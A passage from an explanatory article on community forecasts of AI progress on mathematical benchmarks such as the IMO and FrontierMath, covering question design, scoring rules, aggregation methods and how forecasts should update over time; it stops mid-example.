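# Community forecasts of AI progress on mathematical benchmarks: how they are made, revised and scored

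## What is forecast, and by whom

Community forecasts of AI progress in mathematics are the probabilities, dates or scores that groups of people predict for stated milestones, such as an olympiad gold medal or a given result on a set of test problems. Forecasting websites, prediction markets and survey panels collect individual forecasts, combine them and publish the result. For example, in September 2022, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) asked visitors to the forecasting website Metaculus when an AI would win gold at the programming counterpart of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forty-one people answered, and their combined forecast was 28 November 2025. Metaculus settled the question at 3 February 2025, about ten months earlier.

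The *community prediction* is the single forecast that a platform publishes by combining its users' forecasts. The *resolution criteria* are the written rules for settling a question, and a question "resolves" when someone applies them. A few words in these rules can reverse the result. Manifold, a prediction market where anyone can post a question, had several questions about AI and the July 2025 mathematical olympiad. By 22 July, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had resolved YES for the mathematical contest. A week later, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO. It counted only systems that people outside the developing company could run, and its creator judged that none of those had come close to gold.

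### Date, deadline and score

Questions about AI milestones take three forms. A *date question* asks when an event will happen, and a forecaster answers with a probability distribution over dates. A *deadline question* asks whether an event will happen by a stated date, and the answer is a single probability. A *score question* asks what the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) will be by a stated date, and the answer is a probability distribution over scores.

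Forecasters can be asked about the same milestone, such as a score of 80% on FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, through a date, deadline or score question. Manifold's date question, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, showed 16% for 2025, 41% for 2026, 26% for 2027 and smaller amounts for other years in a copy from July 2025. Adding the probabilities for the years up to 2026 answers the deadline question, giving a chance of about 57% that any system will reach 80% by the end of that year. For the score question, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked a panel for the highest percentage that any AI model would achieve by the first day of 2026, of 2028 and of 2031. Panellists gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile for each date. A panellist whose 75th percentile for 2028 was 80% therefore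 gave the milestone a 25% chance of being reached by the first day of that year.

The forms fit together because the *state of the art*, the best result any AI system has achieved so far, can rise but not fall on an unchanged test. Write T for the date on which the best score first reaches a level s, and M(d) for the best score up to date d. Then T ≤ d exactly when M(d) ≥ s, so

P(T ≤ d) = P(M(d) ≥ s).

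A consistent forecaster can answer all three from one set of beliefs, but a reader can learn more afterwards from some answers than from others. A deadline question on 80%, for example, resolves NO whether the best score is 79% or 30%. The questions also aren't equivalent because their wording differs. The Manifold question allowed any method except training on the test problems, while the panel's question relied on results that Epoch AI reported.

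### The mathematical targets

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the MATH dataset in 2021. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them set aside for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty, and have short answers. An easy problem of this type would be to count the positive divisors of 360 (there are 24). A program checks only the model's final answer against the stored one, allowing for some differences in notation.

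The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, tests the ability to write proofs. Each country can send up to six contestants. According to Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest, they get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Human experts mark each solution from 0 to 7, so a perfect paper earns 42 points. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof gets 1 point at most. One problem from 2024 gave a property of a function and asked contestants to prove that the function must have a second property.

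Roughly the top 8% of contestants take gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze, so the gold threshold depends on how well the human contestants score. In three of the ten years before 2025, full marks on four problems (28 points) were enough for gold, and in the others full marks on five were needed. Anyone forecasting an AI gold must therefore partly predict how hard that year's exam will be for teenagers and whether its hard problems will happen to suit machines. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason.

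Forecasters also had to adapt the contest rules to machines. In Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, an AI had the same time limit as human contestants and no internet access, but could use unlimited computing power. It could write its proofs in ordinary prose or in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program can verify every step.

When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, leading models already scored above 90% on MATH but solved under 2% of the new problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a set of unpublished problems, contributed by more than 60 mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours or days. One published sample is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. A program can check each answer, which may be a large integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression, and reviewers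 checked for problems where a guess would have a 1% chance or better of being right. The model may run code while it works, then submits its answer as a short Python function and gets 1 point or 0. Nobody marks the reasoning, so a model that finds the right answer by an unproved shortcut earns full credit, which it would not at the IMO.

The base set comprises Tiers 1–3. According to the background text that Murphy and colleagues gave their panel, a quarter of the problems were in Tier 1, at the level of a strong undergraduate or an olympiad contestant. Half were in Tier 2, which required graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter were in Tier 3, which required an expert in the relevant specialism. Tier 4 is a separate expansion of exceptionally difficult problems that, according to the same text, would take experts weeks or months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the original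 sizes as 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, all but twelve of them private. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by about two percentage points. Epoch AI gave a margin of ±6 points for the Tier 4 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with ±3 on the base set.

Test conditions also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as many tokens (word fragments) per problem, after seeing them run out increasingly often. Forecasters who had extrapolated from earlier scores could not have accounted for this.

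OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems of the base set. Besiroglu and colleagues disclosed that the company has the problem statements and all the solutions except 50 that Epoch AI held back. A high score by an OpenAI model therefore needs a check for leakage that a competitor's score does not.

At launch, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which proved to be a large underestimate. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026, and the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. The revised benchmark has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. A perfect solver loses the point when the stored answer is wrong, so forecasts of very high scores on the first version were partly forecasts about its errors. The panel's forecasts for 2028 and 2031 still refer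 to the problems as they stood in April 2025, before the revision. Under the panel's resolution criteria, the organisers are to commission tests on those problems or, failing that, ask outside experts.

The Millennium Prize Problems have no answer key. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven open problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* listed six as unsolved in July 2025: the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis, and Yang–Mills existence and mass gap. P versus NP, for example, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Grigori Perelman had already proved the seventh, the Poincaré conjecture.

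A solution would be a long argument that specialists have to read and accept, and question writers have set different criteria for what counts. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that the AI work on its own and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Murphy and colleagues also count an AI that "substantially" assists in a solution, a much easier condition to meet.

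### Calibration, sharpness and scoring

A forecast of 10% may have been sensible even if the event happens, so a single outcome is not enough to judge it. With many forecasts, one can check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events given a 20% chance, for example, should happen about one time in five.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose that 10 of 20 milestones happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely milestones from unlikely ones. A second forecaster gives 90% to ten of the milestones, nine of which happen, and 10% to the other ten, one of which happens. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated and far more informative. Statisticians call this quality *sharpness*, which means that the probabilities lie close to 0 or 100% or, for a date question,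 that the distribution is narrow. Sharp forecasts that are not calibrated are overconfident. In an October 2024 copy of Metaculus' question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2025 to October 2028, a spread of 43 months.

The Brier score rewards both. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared distance between the probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores

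- (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen,
- (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. In the example of the 20 milestones, the first forecaster averages 0.25 and the second 0.09. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a real belief. If the forecaster believes that the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is

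q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and reports 10% expects a score of 0.09. Rounding down to 0% raises the expected score to 0.10, and reporting a cautious-looking 30% raises it to 0.13.

Percentile forecasts need a different scoring rule. A standard rule for a 25th percentile gives a penalty of 0.25 for every point the result lands above the forecast and 0.75 for every point it lands below. If the forecast is 60%, a result of 80% gets a penalty of 5 and a result of 40% gets a penalty of 15. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by naming the score that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below.

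### The forecasters and what accuracy earns them

Anyone with an account can forecast on Metaculus without staking money. On ordinary questions, forecasters earn points and a public track record for accuracy, and some tournaments also offer cash prizes. A community prediction can come from a small number of forecasters. An undated copy of the Millennium question shows 17, while the olympiad question had 281 in October 2024.

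Manifold runs on play money called mana. Users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a share serves as the probability. A trader who believes in a 60% chance while the price stands at 45% expects to gain 0.15 mana on each share that pays 1 mana, and buying pushes the price up towards the trader's estimate. On the question about publicly accessible systems, the five most successful traders made only between 229 and 787 mana. In April 2025 Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve one of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* also advertised a second currency on selected markets, which winners could turn into cash. According to the same page, Manifold's forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. That is the company's own figure for all subjects together, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on questions about AI and mathematics.

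A question's creator usually writes the criteria and often judges the outcome. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one of the larger olympiad markets, had about 2,900 traders as of 12 July 2025. It was to resolve YES if either Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who had publicly disagreed about the odds, acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so the outcome depended on their judgement as well as on the AI's performance.

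Hypermind, a French forecasting company, pays cash prizes to accurate participants in its contests. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest that included questions about AI scores on the MATH benchmark.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, runs an annual survey of volunteers, who may skip any question and compete for a good place on a public leaderboard. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the round for 2025 ranked 413 people, 138 of whom answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 275 afterwards. The later group knew more, so a fair comparison has to rank them separately. The organiser who resolved the questions and chose the scoring method kept his name off the leaderboard. The volunteers were not a representative sample of opinion. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every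 cognitive task was 2030, which the organisers thought fairly aggressive. A leaderboard also weakens the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule provides, because moderate forecasts seldom win and someone who cares only about finishing first therefore does better to exaggerate.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which held a tournament on existential risk in 2022, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and chose whom to invite. It surveys the panel roughly monthly, asking five or six questions each time. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 *superforecasters*, generalists whom Good Judgment Inc. selected for their record on earlier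 questions. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

An expert receives about $167 for each completed survey, a superforecaster $83 and a member of the public $8. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey and the median expert 44, so the difference in fees does not explain the difference in time spent. Participants can also win prizes for well-argued rationales and for accuracy, and the institute ties the accuracy prizes to proper scoring rules.

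Recruiting experts does not remove selection effects. Of the experts invited, 14% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 28% of those who responded. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list and found that the aggregate forecasts barely changed. Reweighting corrects only for traits they could measure, so the forecasts could still be biased if willingness to answer surveys is related to some unmeasured opinion about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and anchoring as further weaknesses of expert surveys, and identifies LEAP's advantage as surveying the same people repeatedly, which shows how individuals change their minds.

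Accuracy prizes also motivate forecasters less when a question resolves further in the future. The panel's first FrontierMath date was 1 January 2026, soon enough for a prize to matter. Its question on the Millennium Prize Problems runs to 2040, and Metaculus has scheduled its own for 2070. Someone who adjusts such a forecast to please colleagues, or gives it little thought, will not receive a bad score for many years.

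## How many forecasts become one community prediction

Suppose five people estimate the probability that an AI will reach some mathematical milestone by the end of 2030, and their answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. To publish one number, a platform needs a rule for *aggregation*, or combining many forecasts into one. The mean is 21.4%, and the median, or middle forecast, is 10%.

Another option is the geometric mean of the odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 2% to odds of about 0.02. Multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting back gives

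(0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 0.4286 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.150, and 0.150/1.150 ≈ 13.1%.

Averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives the same result. The average here is about −1.90. Some analysts then *extremise*, which usually means pushing the aggregate towards 0 or 100%. Multiplying this average by 1.5 gives about −2.84, or a probability of about 5.5%.

The same five people can therefore support a headline figure of 5.5% or 21.4%. The rules also react very differently when one person has a change of mind:

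| Rule | Original five | Lowest drops from 2% to 0.1% | Highest rises from 60% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.4% | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.1% | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | 5.5% | 2.3% | 11.1% |

The median doesn't depend on how far away the other forecasts are. That helps if the person at 95% is careless, but it discards useful information if that person works at an AI company and knows of an unannounced result. The geometric mean is very sensitive to forecasts near 0% or 100%, and a single forecast of exactly 0% would make the aggregate zero. For this reason, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) replaced every 0 with 0.001 and every 1 with 0.999 before pooling the answers of 17 to 34 superforecasters per event.

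### What the rules assume about shared information

Averaging makes most sense when forecasters have the same evidence and their forecasts differ only through random error. Suppose two forecasters start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each then learns something that triples the odds. Both now say 25%. If they read the same paper, 25% is the right aggregate. If they learned two independent facts, someone who knew both would triple the odds twice, reaching 9 to 9, or 50%. The mean, median and geometric mean of their forecasts would still be 25%.

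Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove a general version of this in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. Even if each forecast makes sensible use of some body of information, no body of information would justify a non-trivial weighted average of them. They correct for this by moving the average further from the marginal mean, which is roughly what one would forecast without any of the group's special knowledge. In the example, the average would move up from 25%, away from 10%.

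*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes the more common practice as shifting the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. Multiplying log-odds by 1.5 does this, which implicitly assumes that everyone started from 50%. In the example, it would move the 25% to 16%, which is the wrong direction.

This matters for AI milestones because few people start from 50% on an event that has never happened. Write s for the log-odds at the starting point and m for the average log-odds of the group. Extremising away from the starting point gives

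s + 1.5 × (m − s).

If the five forecasters began at 2%, then s is −3.89 and the result is −0.90, or 29%. The same factor gave 5.5% when the starting point was 50%. Anyone who extremises a forecast about a first-of-its-kind event therefore has to assume a starting point for the forecasters, and people rarely agree on what it should be.

Forecasters on a public website also copy each other to some extent, which weakens the case for extremising. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens to keep the earliest answers from anchoring later ones. Once the prediction is visible, a newcomer who enters 12% because the page shows 12% adds no information.

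### Recency weighting and stale forecasts

For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses a median with *recency weighting*, which gives newer forecasts more influence than older ones:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person.
2. Number these from n = 1 for the oldest to n = N for the newest.
3. Give each a weight of e^√n.
4. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and add up the weights until they reach half of the total. The forecast at that point is the community prediction.

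The order in which forecasts arrive can matter a lot. The weighted median is 30% if the five people answered in ascending order, so that the 60% is the newest forecast, and 5% if they answered in descending order.

Newer forecasts get more weight because many people forecast once and never return. For example, 100 forecasters might all say 10% when a laboratory announces a result that would move each of them to 60%. If only one person a day comes back to update, an ordinary median stays at 10% for the first 49 days. If only 40 people ever come back, the median never moves and an ordinary mean gets stuck at 30%. With the weights above, the 13 newest forecasts have 53% of the total weight, so the community prediction jumps to 60% on day 13. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N people have to update before the aggregate changes substantially, which here would be ten people with 43% of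 the weight.

Giving recent forecasts more weight makes the crowd effectively smaller. Among 100 forecasts, the 50 oldest together have less than 4% of the weight. An average with these weights reduces random error only about as much as an average of 34 equally weighted forecasts. Recent forecasters aren't necessarily better informed, and 13 people who arrive together from the same enthusiastic discussion can outvote the other 87.

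Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, though users can change this default. That period is about five weeks for a question that lasts a year, but more than four years for the Millennium Prize question, which opened in 2024 and runs to 2070.

Withdrawals can change the community prediction even when there is no news. In an example from the Metaculus documentation, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%, although nobody has become more pessimistic. Checking whether the set of forecasters changed can therefore help a reader interpret a drop on a chart.

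Another weakness is that the weights depend on the order of forecasts, not the time between them, so the newest forecast gets the largest weight whether it is an hour or eight months old. Hassoun, in a doctoral thesis, develops weights that adapt to bursts and lulls in forecasting activity. The method in *Kairosis* (2024) estimates, for each moment, the probability that forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. It then weights each forecast by the probability that the latest shift in opinion had already happened when the forecast was made. If there is an 80% chance that the latest shift happened on 3 March and a 20% chance that it happened on 10 March, forecasts from before 3 March get a weight of 0, those from between the two dates get 0.8, and later ones get 1. *Kairosis* reports better accuracy than standard methods and recommends the approach for geopolitical tournaments.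 The approach also seems suited to questions about AI progress, which have long quiet periods between major model releases.

### Combining whole distributions

On questions about a date or a score, each forecaster gives a probability distribution. Metaculus averages these distributions into a *mixture*, again giving recent forecasts more weight. For a date question, the community's probability that the event will have happened by a given date is the weighted mean of the individual probabilities for that date.

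This creates a mismatch with deadline questions. For the same five people, ignoring recency, a deadline question for the end of 2030 would show the median of their answers, 10%, but a date question would show a curve that passes through 21.4% at that point. The two community predictions differ even if each person's answers are consistent, so a gap between two Metaculus pages about the same milestone doesn't prove that the forecasters are confused.

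A mixture also combines two sources of spread:

variance of the mixture = average individual variance + variance of the individual means.

If one person is sure of 2027 and another is sure of 2035, the mixture has a hump at each and its middle half stretches across eight years, although neither person is uncertain. Its median can fall in a year that both consider impossible. The 43-month spread on the open-source olympiad question could likewise come from personal doubt, from disagreement or from both. (Hypermind capped the width of each contestant's distribution, which limited the first of these.)

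Metaculus sometimes splits a question into a group, for example one yes-or-no question per year, and takes a separate median for each. These medians need not sum to 100%. Suppose three people assign 2027, 2028 and 2029 probabilities of 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which sum to only 50%. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus rescales the medians to sum to 100%, which here would give 40%, 40% and 20%.

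Surveys usually publish the median answer, often with the quartiles to show disagreement. A median of people's medians doesn't show how unsure each person is, so Murphy and colleagues also estimate pooled distributions for LEAP. When each panellist has supplied only three percentiles, an analyst has to guess the rest of each distribution by fitting a curve to those points before averaging the curves. The choice of curve matters most in the tails.

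Suppose a panellist's answers give a 25% chance to FrontierMath scores above 70%. If the analyst spreads that probability evenly between 70% and 100%, the chance of a score above 90% is 8.3%. If the analyst instead assumes that the probability density falls in a straight line to zero at 100%, the chance is 2.8%. Both shapes fit the panellist's answers equally well. Pooled probabilities of *saturation*, the point at which scores are too close to the ceiling to separate systems, therefore depend partly on which shape the analyst chooses.

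### How trades set a market price

A prediction market has no list of forecasts to average. On Manifold, traders mostly deal with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and quotes a price. In its simplest version, Manifold's *Maniswap* keeps the product of the two holdings constant. With y YES shares and n NO shares in the pool, the probability is

P = n/(y + n).

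Suppose the pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares. The product is 6 and the probability 40%. A trader who thinks this is too low spends 1 mana on YES:

1. The market maker turns the 1 mana into one YES and one NO share, since exactly one of the pair will pay out 1 mana.
2. It adds both to the pool, which now holds 4 YES and 3 NO.
3. It hands over YES shares until the product is 6 again. This takes 2 shares, leaving 2 YES and 3 NO.

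The trader has bought 2 shares at an average price of 0.50, and the market probability has risen from 40% to 60%. In a pool of 300 YES and 200 NO shares, the same trade would have moved the probability by about a quarter of a percentage point.

With the simple formula, a market can open at 10% only if the pool has nine times as many YES shares as NO shares. For yes-or-no markets created after 15 March 2022, Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes a version that keeps a weighted geometric mean constant, y^p × n^(1 − p), where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool and p is the opening probability that the creator chose. The price is then p when the pool has equal numbers of YES and NO shares.

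Traders move the price until they agree with it, run out of mana or lose interest. The price therefore weights opinions by the amount staked. One textbook case gives an exact answer. Let traders bet against each other at price m, each choosing the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth w and belief p will hold w × p/m if the event happens. These amounts must add up to the total wealth, so

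m = Σwp / Σw,

which is the mean of the beliefs weighted by wealth. With equal wealth, the five forecasters would settle on 21.4%. If the person at 60% had as much mana as the other four together, the price would be 35.9%. On Manifold, where people win mana by having been right, this gives more influence to successful traders, but also to anyone who cares enough about one question to bet heavily.

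One well-informed trader can correct a market price within minutes, because old trades don't slow it the way old forecasts slow a median. But a busy market can still be easy to move. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains that past buyers and sellers have their shares locked in, so a new order needs a current counterparty, either the market maker or someone with a standing limit order. Liquidity grows when new traders join, because Manifold adds mana to the pool for each, or when a user subsidises the market, but trading volume alone doesn't increase it.

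### Which rule is most accurate

On most questions, people disagree less than in the table of five forecasts, so the rules differ less in accuracy than the table might suggest. Forecasters who compared the rules on about 850 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions found that the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median, and that the mean was less accurate than both. The choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule. Weighting people by track record beat weighting by recency, which beat equal weights.

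The first extremising factor they tried made the forecasts slightly worse, but a factor of 1.5 made them better. One of them objected that the Metaculus community had been underconfident before 2020, so some factor was bound to look good in hindsight. When he chose the factor using only the previous 100 questions, the extremised forecast was almost indistinguishable from the median over the next 200 or so. This seems the fairer test, since a forecaster has to choose the factor before the questions resolve.

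Metaculus used to compute a more elaborate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which calibrated and weighted each user. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* reports scores of 0.122 compared with 0.127 across all questions, and notes that the gap can be larger in some categories, including artificial intelligence. Metaculus deprecated the system in November 2024.

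Selecting forecasters can matter as much as weighting them. In a tournament in early 2026, Metaculus combined AI forecasting programs into teams of different sizes and scored them against ten professional human forecasters, where a score of zero meant that the two sides did equally well. The best program alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams included progressively weaker programs and scored worse, until scores levelled off at around fifty programs. Programs built on similar language models probably share more errors than people do, so the best size for a human crowd could be quite different. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

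### Why fifteen forecasters are fragile

A community prediction looks the same on the page whether 15 or 1,500 people contributed to it. With 15 forecasters, Metaculus gives the newest forecast 16% of the total weight and the newest four 53%, so four newcomers who agree with each other can set the community prediction on a deadline question. On a date question, a single newcomer can visibly change it. If 14 people put the chance of success before 2035 at 10% and a newcomer says 60%, the aggregate rises to 18%.

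Small crowds can also be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose that 60% of potential forecasters would give an event a 5% probability and the other 40% would give it a 40% probability. The median of the whole population is 5%. But in a random group of 15, the smaller camp has a majority 21% of the time, which makes the median 40%. In a random group of 101, this happens 2% of the time.

Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* looked at 626 yes-or-no questions that lasted less than a year. It used forecasts from the first quarter of each question's life so that late news would not distort the comparison. According to Metaculus, the study's author, Charles Dillon, estimated that doubling the number of forecasters lowers the average Brier score by 0.012, and concluded that a crowd of ten is not much less reliable than a larger one. At that rate, going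 from 15 to 120 forecasters would lower the score by 0.036, a modest improvement on scores of around 0.12.

These are averages over short-term questions, many of which almost any group would answer similarly. Long-range AI questions split people into camps, so the makeup of a small group matters much more. The Millennium Prize question has 17 forecasters and a horizon of decades, which makes it closer to the two-camp example than to Dillon's sample.

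### When a share of people becomes a probability

An aggregate can also mislead when its description doesn't match what forecasters were predicting. In its first survey, LEAP described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

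Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, set it out in detail. There are three different questions here: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid" as its most common answer, and how many panellists will pick it. In titotal's example, someone believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. This person expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time, and to choose "rapid" wrongly 20% of the time if progress is slower. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

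0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%.

The survey asked forecasters what share of panellists would choose "rapid", so their answers also depend on how they expect the panel to judge progress. Suppose a forecaster expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% otherwise. An answer of 23% then implies that the forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of about 19%. If the forecaster expects 60% and 20% instead, because the panel will be more divided, the same answer implies a probability of 7.5%. Nobody can work out the probability of rapid progress from the published figure without knowing these expectations.

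The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects a share of 80% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Under squared error, which LEAP used, the best answer is the mean, 26%. Under absolute error it would be the median, 10%. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out during the survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it.

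The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute also accepted Bouchard's point that a "best matching" scenario need not have come true in its details.

The institute defended the question's design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario occurred, so a direct probability would be hard to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a stubborn panellist who will call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully predict what other experts will say. He also argued that each of the report's five main findings had other support. titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the rest of the report, but wanted a direct question about the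 probability alongside the ones that can be scored. Adding one seems right, because correcting the description of the result can't establish which question each respondent had in mind.

LEAP's FrontierMath question avoids this problem by asking for a benchmark score. According to the same announcement, 23% of experts predict saturation of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. That figure is a share of experts, not a probability of saturation. If those experts each gave saturation a 60% chance and the others each gave it 20%, the mean probability would be 29% and the median 20%.

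## How a forecast should move as time passes and evidence arrives

Some forecasts should change even when there is no news. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of reaching a milestone in any given year, provided it hasn't reached it already. Statisticians call this conditional chance the *hazard rate*. The chance that the milestone is still ahead after t years is 0.8^t, so the chance of reaching it within five years is

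1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67.2%.

The median date is the point at which 0.8^t falls to one half, about 3.1 years ahead.

Now suppose a year passes and nothing happens. The hazard rate is still 20%, so the median is again 3.1 years ahead, and the median date is a year later than before. A question with the original deadline now has four years left, and its probability falls to 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59.0%.

### Why a median date may drift when a probability should not

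The fall from 67.2% to 59.0% looks like a predictable decline. But at the start of the year there was also a 20% chance that AI would reach the milestone within twelve months, which would have sent the probability to 100%. The average of the two possibilities is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.590 = 0.672,

which is where the forecast started. The same holds for any consistent forecaster: today's probability equals the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. Someone who expects to say 75% next month, on average, already has reason to say 75% now.

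Median dates don't have this property. In the example, the median has an 80% chance of moving a year later, and the event has a 20% chance of happening, typically about half a year from the start. The weighted average of these dates is 3.4 years from the start, so the median moves about three months later on average in the first year. The mean date, 4.5 years from the start, does not drift.

A puzzle by Alan Hájek, which Pruss (2023) retells, shows why drift can seem inevitable. A cable technician will come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and the morning and the afternoon are equally likely. There is bound to be some moment after 8 when he hasn't come yet, and the afternoon is then more likely than it was at 8. But nobody can name that moment in advance. If all arrival times are equally likely, there is a 7/8 chance that he hasn't come by 9 a.m., which raises the probability of the afternoon to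 57%, and a 1/8 chance that he has, which lowers it to zero. The weighted average is still 50%. Open questions about AI milestones are like the cases in which the technician hasn't come, because the milestones haven't been reached yet. People who browse only those questions will therefore see many forecast dates slip, even if the forecasters are doing everything right.

### A milestone that can happen only once a year

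The International Mathematical Olympiad takes place once a year, usually in July. If AI has a 20% chance of a first gold at each contest, and in August five contests remain before a deadline, the forecast is again 67.2%. Without other news, it should stay there for eleven months, then go to 100% if AI wins gold or 59.0% if it doesn't. A forecaster who lowers it by 0.7 points every month is making a mistake, because months without a contest provide no evidence and use up none of the remaining chances.

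The chance that AI has won gold is 48.8% after three contests and 59.0% after four, so the median is the fourth contest. If AI fails at the first contest, the median moves to the fifth. Forecast dates for olympiad gold should therefore slip mostly in July, when the contest is held.

How far the median should slip depends on what the forecaster believes about later contests. If AI is improving, the chances of gold might be 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% at the first four. The median is then the fourth contest, and it stays there after a failure at the first, because the chance of gold by the fourth is still 66%.

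A forecaster who doesn't know the hazard rate should react more strongly to a failure, because it is also evidence that the rate is low. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a method for this, first developed in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to forecast human-level AI. The method treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The user chooses a chance for the first trial and a number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. With a first-trial chance of 20% and one virtual success, the chance at the next contest after n failures is 1/(5 + n), so one failure lowers it from 20% to 16.7%. The median forecast for the first success then moves from the fourth contest to the sixth.

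One uneventful year can thus justify a slip of zero, one or two years.

### Updating on a benchmark result

Suppose that a deadline question stands at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, when a laboratory announces a surprisingly high benchmark score. The forecaster judges that such a score had a 30% chance of appearing by now if AI is going to reach the milestone in time, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two chances, the *likelihood ratio*:

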